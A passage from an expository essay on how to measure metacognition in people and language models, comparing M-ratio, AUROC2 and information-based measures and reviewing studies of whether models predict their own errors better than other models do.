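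They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations exceeds a threshold. The rule might be very reliable, but it could work like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms without representing the temperature to anything.

This requirement is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, and Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test. A user who only wants to know when to double-check an answer might be content with a reliable warning. The stricter requirement matters more to someone asking whether a model has the kind of self-monitoring that people are often thought to have.

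### The same distinction in human confidence

Psychologists have to separate similar possibilities in people. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) does this with mathematical models of someone saying whether a pattern is moving left or right.

Let *d* be the true direction, with 1 for right and −1 for left. She receives noisy evidence *x*, drawn from a bell curve centred on *d* with standard deviation σ, and answers "right" if *x* is above zero. In a first-order model, her confidence depends on the same evidence as her decision. If both directions are equally likely, the probability that she is right is

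1 / (1 + *e*^(−2|*x*|/σ²)).

With σ = 1, evidence of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73%, and evidence of 0 gives 50%. Her confidence can't fall below 50%, because any evidence against her answer would have led her to give the other one.

In a second-order model, the part of her that judges confidence has its own evidence, *y*, which may be only partly correlated with *x*, and has no direct access to *x* itself. It infers the chance that she was right from *y*, the answer she gave, and a rough estimate of how reliable her decisions are.

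Suppose *x* and *y* have independent errors and σ = 1 for both. She is right 84% of the time, so her answer alone favours the direction she chose by about 5.3 to 1. If *y* is 1.5, it favours "right" by *e*³, or about 20 to 1. Combining the two gives these levels of confidence:

| When she rates her confidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Before answering, if she expects to answer "right" | 95% |
| After answering "right" | 99% |
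| After answering "left" | 21% |

At 21%, she thinks she has probably made a mistake, as people often do just after pressing the wrong button. This doesn't show which kind of model is correct, because a first-order model can also produce confidence below 50% if more evidence arrives after the decision.

But the models make different predictions about the effect of answering. In a first-order model, her answer gives her no new information, because her confidence is already based on the evidence that determined her answer. So it shouldn't matter whether she rates her confidence before or after answering, provided no further evidence arrives. In a second-order model, her answer is a clue to evidence she can't otherwise reach. Rating afterwards should help her distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and should lower her confidence on average. When *y* is 1.5, for example, her average confidence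 falls from 95% to 84%, because her answer sometimes conflicts with *y*.

Fleming and Daw found a published experiment that tested this. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who answered before rating their confidence were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated first. Their confidence was also lower overall, but that difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments in which information about the first response improved people's confidence judgments. Average confidence fell in only one of them.

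These findings favour the second-order model, though answering first may also give people more time to consider the evidence. Not all judgments about oneself need a second-order explanation. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* examined people's ratings of how much control they had over an action. Both kinds of model could explain why sensory noise affected the ratings, but after a closer comparison the researchers concluded that the ratings didn't involve metacognitive processing.

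Fleming and Daw's use of "second-order" doesn't imply privileged access. They point out that judging somebody else's decision takes the same calculation. The evidence *y* could belong to a friend who watched the same pattern and heard the answer.

### Knowing oneself as one knows others

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that we always learn about our own beliefs, desires and decisions by interpreting ourselves, with the same ability we use to understand other people. The interpretation is fast and unconscious, so we don't notice it. Carruthers allows that we can introspect perceptions and mental images.

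Part of his evidence is that people often invent explanations of themselves without realising it. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. This suggests they were working out a plausible reason, as an observer might. The experiment is weaker evidence about beliefs and desires themselves, because a shopper could be wrong about why she preferred a pair and still know directly that she preferred it.

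If Carruthers is right, a definition that requires a special mechanism for inspecting one's own thoughts is too strict, because people would fail to meet it whenever they reported their beliefs. Comșa and Shanahan's definition fits his view better because it allows a model to learn about itself by reasoning about its own behaviour. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that introspection by inference is easier to achieve, and direct their criticism at the stronger claim that language models can inspect their own hidden states.

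Carruthers's view still allows a person to have evidence about her own mind that others lack. She may infer that she is unsure of a name from how slowly it came to mind, or from an image that won't quite form. A friend with the same skill at interpretation doesn't have that evidence. Her self-knowledge can therefore be both inferential and privileged. The problem with Gemini's report about its temperature was that anyone could have made the same inference from the same sentence, not that it used inference.

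Carruthers would not accept every causal link as metacognition either, as his objection to the animal experiments showed. He still requires a thought about one's own mind, but not direct access to the state that thought is about.

### An experiment for each definition

To test for a causal link, a researcher should vary the internal state at random while keeping the question the same. For sampling temperature, she could run the same prompts at a low and a high setting and check whether the model's reports of its temperature differ within each prompt. With 100 reports at each setting, chance alone can produce a difference of about 14 percentage points in either direction. If a model reported a high temperature 60% of the time at the high setting and 40% of the time at the low one, the 20-point difference would therefore show a real but unreliable link.

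Testing privileged access also requires outside observers. They should have the same question, the same record of the system's past behaviour and at least as much computing power, and the researcher should decide beforehand whether they can run the system themselves. For a language model, one observer should be a closely related model, ideally one trained on the same text from a different random starting point. Another should be a simple program that sees only the question. The test result is the system's lead over the best observer. If C's confidence depends only on the subject of the question, an observer who knows C's record can match it, so C has no lead.

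To test for second-order representation, a researcher needs cases in which a simpler mechanism would give a different result. Suppose a model reports that someone has altered its activations, and she suspects that the model is only detecting how large they are. She can alter some activations without making them larger, and use unusual questions to produce large activations without altering them. A model that represents the alteration should report it only in the first case. Researchers who inject concepts into a model's activations and ask whether it notices must rule out similar explanations.

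She should then look for the mechanism inside the model. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the mechanism responds to all the relevant kinds of abnormality, and whether the model uses it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt or correcting itself. She could also disable it. If the model's answers stay as good but its judgments about them get worse, the mechanism is probably separate from the one that produces the answers. Singh and colleagues would treat even this as strong evidence rather than proof.

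## Should the measure be corrected for skill at the task?

Two systems' judgments about themselves are easy to compare when their answers are equally good. Usually one system's answers are better, and whoever compares them has to decide whether to correct the measure for that difference in skill.

Suppose an experienced doctor and a trainee each read 100 scans, half of which show a tumour, and mark some of their readings as confident.

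| | Doctor | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings | 84 | 69 |
| Confident and right | 50 | 41 |
| Confident and wrong | 4 | 11 |
| Share of confident readings that are right | 93% | 79% |

A hospital that plans to recheck only the doubtful scans can rely more on the doctor than on the trainee. But by the standard calculation, only the trainee makes full use of what she sees when she rates her confidence. A doctor who saw as much as this one and used all of it would have made about two confident mistakes instead of four.

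People who act on a system's answers want to know how far to trust them, whether the reason is skill or metacognition. But researchers who study metacognition as an ability want to measure it separately from skill. Fleming and Lau trace this aim to Thomas Nelson, who argued that a measure of insight into one's memory should have no built-in relation to how good the memory is.

Without a correction, the measure depends on skill at the task. Someone who guesses the results of fair coin tosses can't tell her right guesses from her wrong ones, however good her insight, because the right ones are right only by luck. Her AUROC2, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, will be about 0.5. Under signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, AUROC2 also depends on skill for people who do better than guess. Readers who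 use all their evidence have an AUROC2 of about 0.66 at the trainee's level of skill and 0.80 at the doctor's.

### From d′ to M-ratio

The theory assumes that each scan gives the reader some amount of evidence for a tumour. The evidence follows one bell curve across scans with a tumour and another, with a lower average, across scans without one. If the two curves have the same width, the reader's skill is d′, the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

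Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but a researcher can work out d′ from the reader's responses:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* again converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The doctor reports a tumour in 84% of the scans that have one and 16% of those that don't, so her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. The trainee's rates are 69% and 31%, which give a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the doctor became readier to report tumours, her rates might rise to 93% and 31%. Her accuracy would drop to 81%, but her d′ would still be 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. In this way d′ separates skill from a leaning toward one response.

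An ideal rater bases her confidence on the same evidence as her decision, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the point where she would change her mind. Her d′ and the places where she draws her lines therefore determine how often she will be confident when right and when wrong. Both readers in the example were confident in about 59% of their right readings. These are the figures for ideal raters who do the same:

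| d′ of the ideal rater | Share of wrong readings marked confident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 14% |

The doctor was confident in about 24% of her wrong readings, so an ideal rater would need a d′ of 1.5 to produce her ratings. This value is her meta-d′. Dividing it by her actual d′ of 2 gives an M-ratio of 0.75. The trainee's meta-d′ and M-ratio are both 1. If finer ratings followed the same pattern, the doctor's AUROC2 would be about 0.73 and the trainee's 0.66. The doctor therefore scores higher than the trainee on AUROC2 but lower on M-ratio.

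When the ratings have more than two confidence levels, a program searches for the meta-d′ that best fits all of them, while holding the reader's bias toward one response fixed relative to her sensitivity. The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced this method in 2012.

Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. Liu and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer, such as a second look. Rahnev warns against assuming either interpretation. Mixing easy and hard items can raise the M-ratio, because anyone can be more confident about the easy ones. Varying the threshold between "tumour" and "no tumour" from one item to the next can also change it.

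The ideal depends on the bell curves. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, considers someone who either knows the answer for certain or guesses between the two options. If she knew 38% of the answers, she would be right 69% of the time, like the trainee. But by being certain when she knew and unsure when she guessed, she would reach an AUROC2 of 0.78, well above the supposed ideal of 0.66. Her M-ratio would be far above 1, even though her confidence used no information beyond what she used to answer. Recalling facts may be more like this than like reading scans, which is a reason to be cautious about a language model's high M-ratio on factual questions.

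### Counting bits

Dayan proposes a measure that doesn't need the bell curves: how much does knowing the confidence rating reduce uncertainty about whether the answer is right? If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the uncertainty in bits is

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. System C got 70 of its 100 answers right. Before we see its confidence, our uncertainty about any one answer is *h*(0.7) = 0.881 bits. For the sixty answers with 90% confidence, the uncertainty is *h*(0.9) = 0.469 bits, and for the forty with 40% confidence, it is *h*(0.4) = 0.971 bits. The average after seeing the confidence is

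0.6 × 0.469 + 0.4 × 0.971 = 0.670 bits.

C's confidence therefore conveys 0.881 − 0.670 = 0.212 bits (before rounding), or 24% of the total, while A's conveys nothing and B's conveys all 0.881 bits. Dayan analyzes the confidence ratings of a volunteer who judged which way a faint pattern was tilted. The volunteer was right on 855 of 998 trials, including 415 of the 420 with high confidence, and the ratings conveyed 0.094 of 0.593 bits, or 16%.

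These percentages still depend on skill at the task. An ideal rater with a d′ of 1 conveys 0.052 of 0.891 bits, or 6%. At a d′ of 2, an ideal rater conveys about 0.117 of 0.631 bits, or 19%. The percentage triples although both raters use all their evidence. Dayan therefore also offers a second version, which takes the information a rater conveys and divides it by the information an ideal rater with the same d′ would convey. This version corrects for skill, but it relies on d′ and the bell curves again.

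Skill at the task is sometimes a poor standard for judging confidence ratings. In one of Dayan's simulations, the part of the system that answers has a d′ of 1, while the part that rates confidence receives much better information of its own. The M-ratio is 4.5, and the ratings convey 12 times as much information as those of the ideal rater. It is more useful to know that the ratings remove 70% of the uncertainty. A similar problem would arise with a language model that answered from memory and then looked up the answer before rating its confidence.

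The information measure works for any kind of question and, unlike M-ratio, gives a higher score to a system that makes finer distinctions. A rater who separates answers that are 80–85% likely to be right from those that are 85–90% likely conveys more information than one who lumps them together. But small samples inflate the measure, so researchers shuffle the ratings at random, see how much information seems to remain, and subtract it. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the higher ratings go to right or wrong answers. If B had given 95% to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones, its ratings would still convey 100% of the information, though its AUROC2 would be 0.

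### How well the corrections work

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) tested M-ratio on the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with data from 6,912 people. For each extra unit of d′, M-ratio was lower by 0.08 on average. That is small compared with a typical M-ratio of about 0.8, but enough to create a false finding in a large study. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it worked less well, as the difference dropped by 0.17 per unit of d′. Subtraction fails because someone who rates her confidence at random has a meta-d′ of zero, so the difference is −d′, and she seems to get worse at metacognition as she gets better at the task.

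Rahnev compared 17 measures and found a similar result. From the hardest to the easiest condition, AUROC2 rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while M-ratio fell by only 0.18 and the difference measure by 0.58. Division therefore removes most of the dependence on skill but overcorrects slightly.

Guggenmos explains why no correction works in every case. A researcher can adjust the difficulty for each person until everyone is right equally often, but this mixes easy and hard items, which inflates the M-ratio, possibly by different amounts for different people. If she keeps the difficulty fixed, some people will be right more often than others. She can then adjust for skill statistically, but people who are good at a task may also have better insight into how they are doing, and the adjustment would remove that real difference along with the false one.

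M-ratio is also noisy. Even among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Guggenmos divided each person's trials into two interleaved halves and found that the correlation between their M-ratios was at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials per half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. Rahnev found high correlations with only 100 trials, and suggests that Guggenmos's were lower because many of the experiments mixed several conditions.

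The repeatability of M-ratio depends on accuracy as well as the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, the correlation between M-ratios from two sessions was about 0.4 when people were right 60% of the time and about 0.8 when they were right 80% of the time. M-ratio is erratic when accuracy is near chance because it divides by d′, which is then close to zero. Guggenmos therefore recommends an accuracy of about 80% and at least 400 trials. People's M-ratios were more repeatable when they gave the answer and the confidence rating in a single response, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.51 when the rating came afterwards.

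Interleaved halves can't show whether a person's score holds from one day to the next. Guggenmos calls this comparison test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that it is really split-half reliability. Rahnev looked at 70 people who did the same task on six days, and found that M-ratio was not at all stable:

| Trials per day | Reliability of M-ratio across days |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
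| 200 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.42 |

With 400 trials, the reliability of d′ was 0.84. The uncorrected measures, including AUROC2, were more stable than M-ratio, but perhaps only because they partly measure skill, which is stable. Correcting for skill may therefore have shown that these experiments measure lasting differences in people's metacognition poorly. This is one dataset from one perceptual task, but it is a reason to doubt rankings of people by M-ratio. The problem is probably smaller for language models, since a researcher can run thousands of trials on a fixed version of a model.

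Rahnev concludes that none of the other 16 measures clearly outperforms M-ratio, though three did about as well. Two of them apply the same kind of correction to gamma and phi, and the third estimates how much noise enters between the decision and the confidence rating. For tasks where d′ is above 1, Rahnev recommends using M-ratio by default, alongside at least one other measure. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, however, finds no clear answer yet to how researchers should define and measure this kind of efficiency, and proposes deriving it from an explicit model of how ratings arise.

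### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral

Servajean and Servajean also calculated M-ratios for the three models and three sentence tasks from their experiment on risky responses. This time the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each M-ratio came from at least 10,000 sentences, far more than is practical with a human volunteer.

M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings fell short of the ideal on every task. GPT-5's M-ratio exceeded DeepSeek's by 0.16 at telling positive sentences from negative ones and by 0.21 at telling speech from writing. At spotting a deleted "the", GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to be conclusive.

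AUROC2 closely followed d′ across the nine combinations of model and task, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's AUROC2 changed significantly from one task to another, but neither model's M-ratio did. In one comparison, Mistral's M-ratio on speech and writing was higher than DeepSeek's on positive and negative sentences, but its AUROC2 was lower because its task was harder.

Servajean and Servajean conclude that researchers should use M-ratio whenever they can, but they also say that they care about outcomes, such as whether confidence predicts correctness, and not about whether the models really monitor themselves. For someone who cares only about outcomes, the case for correcting for skill is weaker than they suggest. The measures clashed when one model on one task was compared with a different model on a different task, a comparison few users would need to make. When the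 three models did the same task, AUROC2 and M-ratio led to much the same conclusions. The correction is more useful to a developer, because an M-ratio of 0.65 suggests that the confidence ratings could improve without any improvement in the answers.

However, some sentences in these tasks are obviously positive and others are ambiguous, and this mix of easy and hard items can inflate M-ratio. The developer therefore shouldn't read 0.90 as "90% of the way to perfect".

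### Wang's separation method

Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, therefore turn a multiple-choice question into several two-way ones by pairing the right option with each wrong one. They present each pair in both orders, and the model chooses an option and gives its confidence. They then fit the d′ that would explain the model's confidence ratings if its metacognition were optimal, and divide it by the model's actual d′, so their score is in effect an M-ratio.

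They tested three models on eight sets of questions, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and business ethics. These are the average scores for three ways of obtaining confidence:

| How the researchers obtained confidence | LLaMA2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a number | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Asked for several candidate answers with probabilities | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
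| Checked how far repeated answers agreed | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 scored highest with every method. But its score doubled when the researchers measured confidence by comparing repeated answers instead of asking for a number, so the score depends on both the model and how its confidence is measured.

As evidence that the method separates metacognition from skill, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's score hardly changed across the eight sets. Its standard deviation was less than 1% of its average, compared with 29% to 73% for AUROC. But a steady measure isn't necessarily valid, since a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is also steady. GPT-3.5's metacognition may also be better in medicine than in arithmetic, in which case a valid measure should give different scores.

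The scores seem too steady. The global facts and business ethics sets each contain about 100 questions, which become about 600 two-way questions. If GPT-3.5's underlying accuracy were 70% on both, chance would typically move the observed accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or almost 3% of its value. A ratio of two estimates should fluctuate more than that, so a spread below 1% needs explaining. The 73% variation in AUROC is also odd, because it is possible only if AUROC is below 0.5 on some sets, which would mean that GPT-3.5 was more confident when it was wrong.

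### When there is no two-way decision

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows how a correction can go wrong on open-ended questions. The study covers four small open models: Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, and two versions of Llama 3, one trained only to predict text and the other also trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second collection, all at each of seven sampling temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. The measure of confidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer.

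In the first version of the study, ranking the models by M-ratio reversed their ranking by AUROC2. Mistral had the highest AUROC2 and the lowest M-ratio, while Gemma had the lowest AUROC2 and tied for the highest M-ratio. Cacioli concluded that someone choosing a model by AUROC2 would choose the wrong one. If each model gave only the half of its answers it was most confident in, Gemma would be right 77.4% of the time and Mistral 70.7%.

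However, that comparison doesn't support M-ratio. Gemma was right 60.0% of the time overall and Mistral 42.7%. Discarding the less confident half reduced Gemma's lead from 17 points to 7. Mistral's confidence was better at picking out its right answers, but Gemma still came out ahead because it had more right answers to begin with.

The larger problem was the M-ratio itself. To calculate d′, a researcher needs a decision between two responses, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". A model that answers "Who wrote *Emma*?" doesn't make one. The first version instead treated "right answer" and "wrong answer" as the two kinds of scan, and high and low confidence as the two responses. For system C, the same method would give a d′ of

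*z*(54/70) − *z*(6/30) = 0.74 − (−0.84) = 1.58,

which describes how well C's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and is no measure of its skill at answering. Meta-d′ then comes from the same table of confidence and correctness. Dividing one by the other compares the confidence ratings with themselves, so the M-ratio has to be near 1. What variation remained mostly reflected whether confidence was more spread out among right answers or among wrong ones. A measure of that difference in spread ranked the four models almost exactly as M-ratio did, with a correlation of 0.95.

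In July 2026 Cacioli replaced M-ratio with Dayan's information measure, expressed as a share of the total uncertainty. The ranking reversed:

| Model | Accuracy | M-ratio, first version | AUROC2 | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60% | 1.05 | 0.75 | 14% |
| Llama 3, instructions | 54% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 28% |
| Llama 3, text only | 43% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 33% |

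Results for particular subjects changed just as much. Arts and literature went from Mistral's weakest subject to its strongest, and geography went from Gemma's strongest to its weakest. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (April 2026) had already cited Cacioli's earlier finding that M-ratio varies between subjects, and described a plan to find a model's weakest subject and train the model only on that. Under this plan, Mistral would have been trained on arts and literature if the original M-ratios were used.

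The replacement measure avoids the problem of the missing decision by dropping the correction for skill. All four models were right between 43% and 60% of the time, so their total uncertainty was nearly the same, and dividing by it left the models in the same order as AUROC2. Cacioli acknowledges that the less accurate models may have scored well because they made cruder mistakes. A wild guess is easier to doubt than a near miss, and an accurate model's few errors tend to be near misses. Correcting for this would require d′, which can't be calculated from these questions.

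All of these figures also depend on how a program marked the answers. It accepted answers that matched a listed answer exactly or were at least 85% similar to one. It would reject "It was Paris" if the only listed answer were "Paris", because the extra words lower the similarity to 59%.

Errors like these can make confidence look informative when it isn't. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, gets 40 of each right, and is always more confident in the short ones. Its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its AUROC2 is 0.5. If the marking program misses half of the right answers among the long ones, the measured AUROC2 will be 0.71. No correction for skill would catch this, because the error is in the marking. Before comparing models, a researcher should have people check a sample of the marked answers, both long and short.

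### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about what the measure is for, which no experiment can settle. The hospital needs to know how often each reader's confident readings are right and how many scans it would have to recheck. Correcting for skill would give the trainee credit for making good use of weaker evidence, which wouldn't help the hospital. The correction might be very useful to a medical school deciding what to teach each of them, since the doctor could improve by learning when to doubt herself, while the trainee mainly needs to learn to read scans.

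Whether a stable ability remains after correcting for skill is a factual question. If one does, a model's M-ratio on one set of two-choice tasks should help predict how well its confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones on a new task, even when we already know its accuracy on the new task and its AUROC2 on the old ones.

To find out whether correcting for skill is useful, a researcher could test a few dozen models on several tasks with two possible answers, each at two or three fixed levels of difficulty, with people checking the answer key. She should first confirm that M-ratio stays about the same when only the difficulty changes, and falls when she scrambles some of the confidence ratings. Then she could use half of the tasks to predict AUROC2 on the rest. If M-ratio improved the predictions, it would be measuring something about the models that skill doesn't explain, and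 developers would have a reason to track it separately. If it didn't, accuracy and AUROC2 would be enough for comparing these models, and it would be hard to justify calling M-ratio a measure of an ability.

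## Do models know more about their errors than an outside observer does?

Suppose, as before, that the sixty questions System C is confident about are all on geography and the other forty are all on chemistry. An observer who knows C's record in each subject can match its confidence ratings exactly, so the ratings are no evidence that C consulted its internal states.

A researcher looking for privileged access therefore has to check whether the system predicts its own errors better than outside observers do. She can score each set of predictions by AUROC, which is the same calculation as AUROC2 but applied to anyone's predictions about the system's answers. Then she subtracts:

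lead = AUROC of the system's own predictions − AUROC of the best observer's predictions.

C's lead is 0.786 − 0.786 = 0. If she tries many observers, she should choose the best one on some of the questions and calculate the lead on the rest. Otherwise the luckiest observer will look better than it is, which could hide a small lead.

### Llama and Qwen predict each other

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues took two models trained on different text and trained each to predict, from the question alone, which trivia questions it would get right and which the other model would. The first model predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.872, and the second predicted the first's with 0.846. Both models predicted the second model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.863.

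Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a larger version with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models wrote out answers to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and a third model marked them using the answer key. The researchers trained each model on about 10,000 marked questions to predict its own results, and separately to predict the other's, then tested the predictions on about 3,500 further questions. The predictor was given only the question in some tests, and the written answer as well in others.

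| Model to predict | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight the first two accuracy figures, 77.6% and 78.2%, as a sign that Llama has no advantage in predicting itself. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a program that always predicted "right" would do as well as either. AUROC is more informative, because that program would score only 0.5.

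Measured by AUROC, Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Llama's errors from the question alone, and clearly better than Llama at predicting its own. Qwen may just be the better predictor. Averaging over both targets cancels out that difference, and the models' AUROC is then 0.0125 higher for predicting their own errors than for predicting each other's. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.009 and 0.005. All three differences are positive, but they are small enough that they could be due to chance, and they would make no practical difference to a user.

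When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly. In a comparison of five smaller models without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. It scored 0.822 when judging Gemma 3 4B's answers, while Gemma scored only 0.587 when judging its own.

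Researchers have found much the same when models predict their behaviour instead of their errors. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on claims about their own behaviour and about the other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports that models have no consistent advantage in explaining themselves. These results are in tension with the self-prediction advantage that Binder and colleagues found.

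### Asking the models directly

Training might disturb whatever self-knowledge a model has. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) instead asked twenty models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say before trying each question whether they could answer it. The questions came from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

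For seven combinations of model and benchmark, one study asked the model the same yes-or-no question twenty times and used its share of yeses to predict its success. The study compared this with a poll of all the models, each asked once. The poll predicted success better in six cases, and the seventh was nearly a tie. On general knowledge, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's own answers had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the poll.

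They also tested whether, when one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it couldn't, the first was more likely to succeed where the second failed. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the average for general knowledge was 0.037. The relation disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. A weak model that usually predicts failure and a strong one that usually predicts success will produce a small positive score even if their predictions contain no information about particular questions.

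On one mathematics benchmark, the relation held among equally accurate models, but Moran and Whiting found that models trained to reason often solved the problem when asked only whether they could. Their confidence came from attempting the task, which an observer could also do. The study's yes-or-no format is a limitation because it would hide any difference between a confident yes and a hesitant one.

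### When models fail on the same questions

There may be little private information to find on an ordinary test, because models tend to succeed and fail together. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's accuracy across MMLU subjects is specific to that model. If *r* is the correlation between its results and the average of other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, their estimate is

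1 − (*r*/*c*)².

It is about 4%, so even a model that understood its own peculiarities perfectly could show very little of that understanding by predicting its score in each subject.

A model has more room to outperform an outside observer when the task is to predict its results on individual questions, but agreement between models is still a problem. A model O might predict perfectly which questions it will get right, yet have no information about a target model T. If O and T are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, O can predict T's results with 80% accuracy by assuming they will match its own. T could have a real signal about its own errors and still predict its results no more accurately than O does.

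*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) argues that this is why earlier studies found nothing. The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last word of each question, before it answered. They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or another model's activations for the same question.

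The null result was reproduced on the full question sets. Only Gemma 2 9B had a lead, of about 0.02 on factual questions. Its activations were also the best for predicting the other models' errors, so it may just represent questions better. The models got the same result on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

### Testing only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues next tested the same classifiers only on questions that the target model got right and the observer model got wrong, or the reverse. Predicting the target's result by assuming it matches the observer's is useless on these questions, because the two results always differ.

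They deliberately did not retrain the classifiers on these questions. In a training set made up entirely of disagreements, T is always wrong when O is right, and vice versa. A classifier reading O's activations could therefore learn to predict T's correctness perfectly by predicting O's and reversing the result, using only information about O.

On the factual questions, the target's own activations now gave better predictions than the observer's in all nine combinations of model and question set, closing about 5% of the gap between the observer's score and a perfect score. For example, if the observer's AUROC is 0.50 and the target's is 0.534, the target closes 0.034/0.50, or 6.8%, of the gap. In mathematics, the target's activations gave no advantage.

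The leads were small. With the larger Qwen3 32B added as another observer, the three original models led by 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions, averaged over the network's layers (its successive stages of processing). Seven of the nine leads were still statistically significant. The published figures imply that the target's activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, where guessing would score 0.50. Using each classifier's best layer instead of the average gave leads of 0.03 to 0.08.

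The questions on which the models disagree are unusual and often near the limit of what they know, and a model's own activations might remain more predictive on hard questions for some reason unrelated to self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of classifier equally, but the observers' predictions worsened more than the target's.

The selection deals with difficulty, but it also picks out exactly the questions on which O's knowledge of itself is misleading about T. If O always assumed that T would do as O does, it would be wrong about all twenty disagreements and have an AUROC of 0. A target that guessed at random would then lead by 0.5. The actual observers scored roughly 0.48 to 0.56, far from 0, but the leads are so small that even a slight distortion matters.

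A lead on disagreements is therefore evidence that at least one of the two models has information about its own success, but it doesn't show which one. Since leads appeared throughout the three models, probably at least two of them have such information. A third model would be a fairer observer. Where T and O disagree, it must agree with one of them, so selecting those cases doesn't automatically make its information about its own success misleading about T.

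A difference between facts and mathematics is plausible because knowing where a minor actor was born depends on what a model happened to read, while a long calculation is hard for every model. The lead on factual questions was also absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which fits a signal that comes from recalling the fact. But the evidence from mathematics is uneven. One set had over 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models and showed no lead. The other had only 142 to 216, so chance could move an AUROC by 0.08 or more.

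Nor can agreement between models explain every null result. Blandfort and Pawar also tested behaviours on which models differ much more than they do in accuracy, such as breaking a company's rules while serving a customer. Across their nine tests, models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. (Some of these predictions concerned long interactions of which the model saw only the start, so they would have been difficult for anyone.)

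### Correct, or only believed correct

A classifier trained to detect correct answers may instead detect the model's own judgement of an answer, since models usually judge their correct answers to be correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on answers that the model misjudged.

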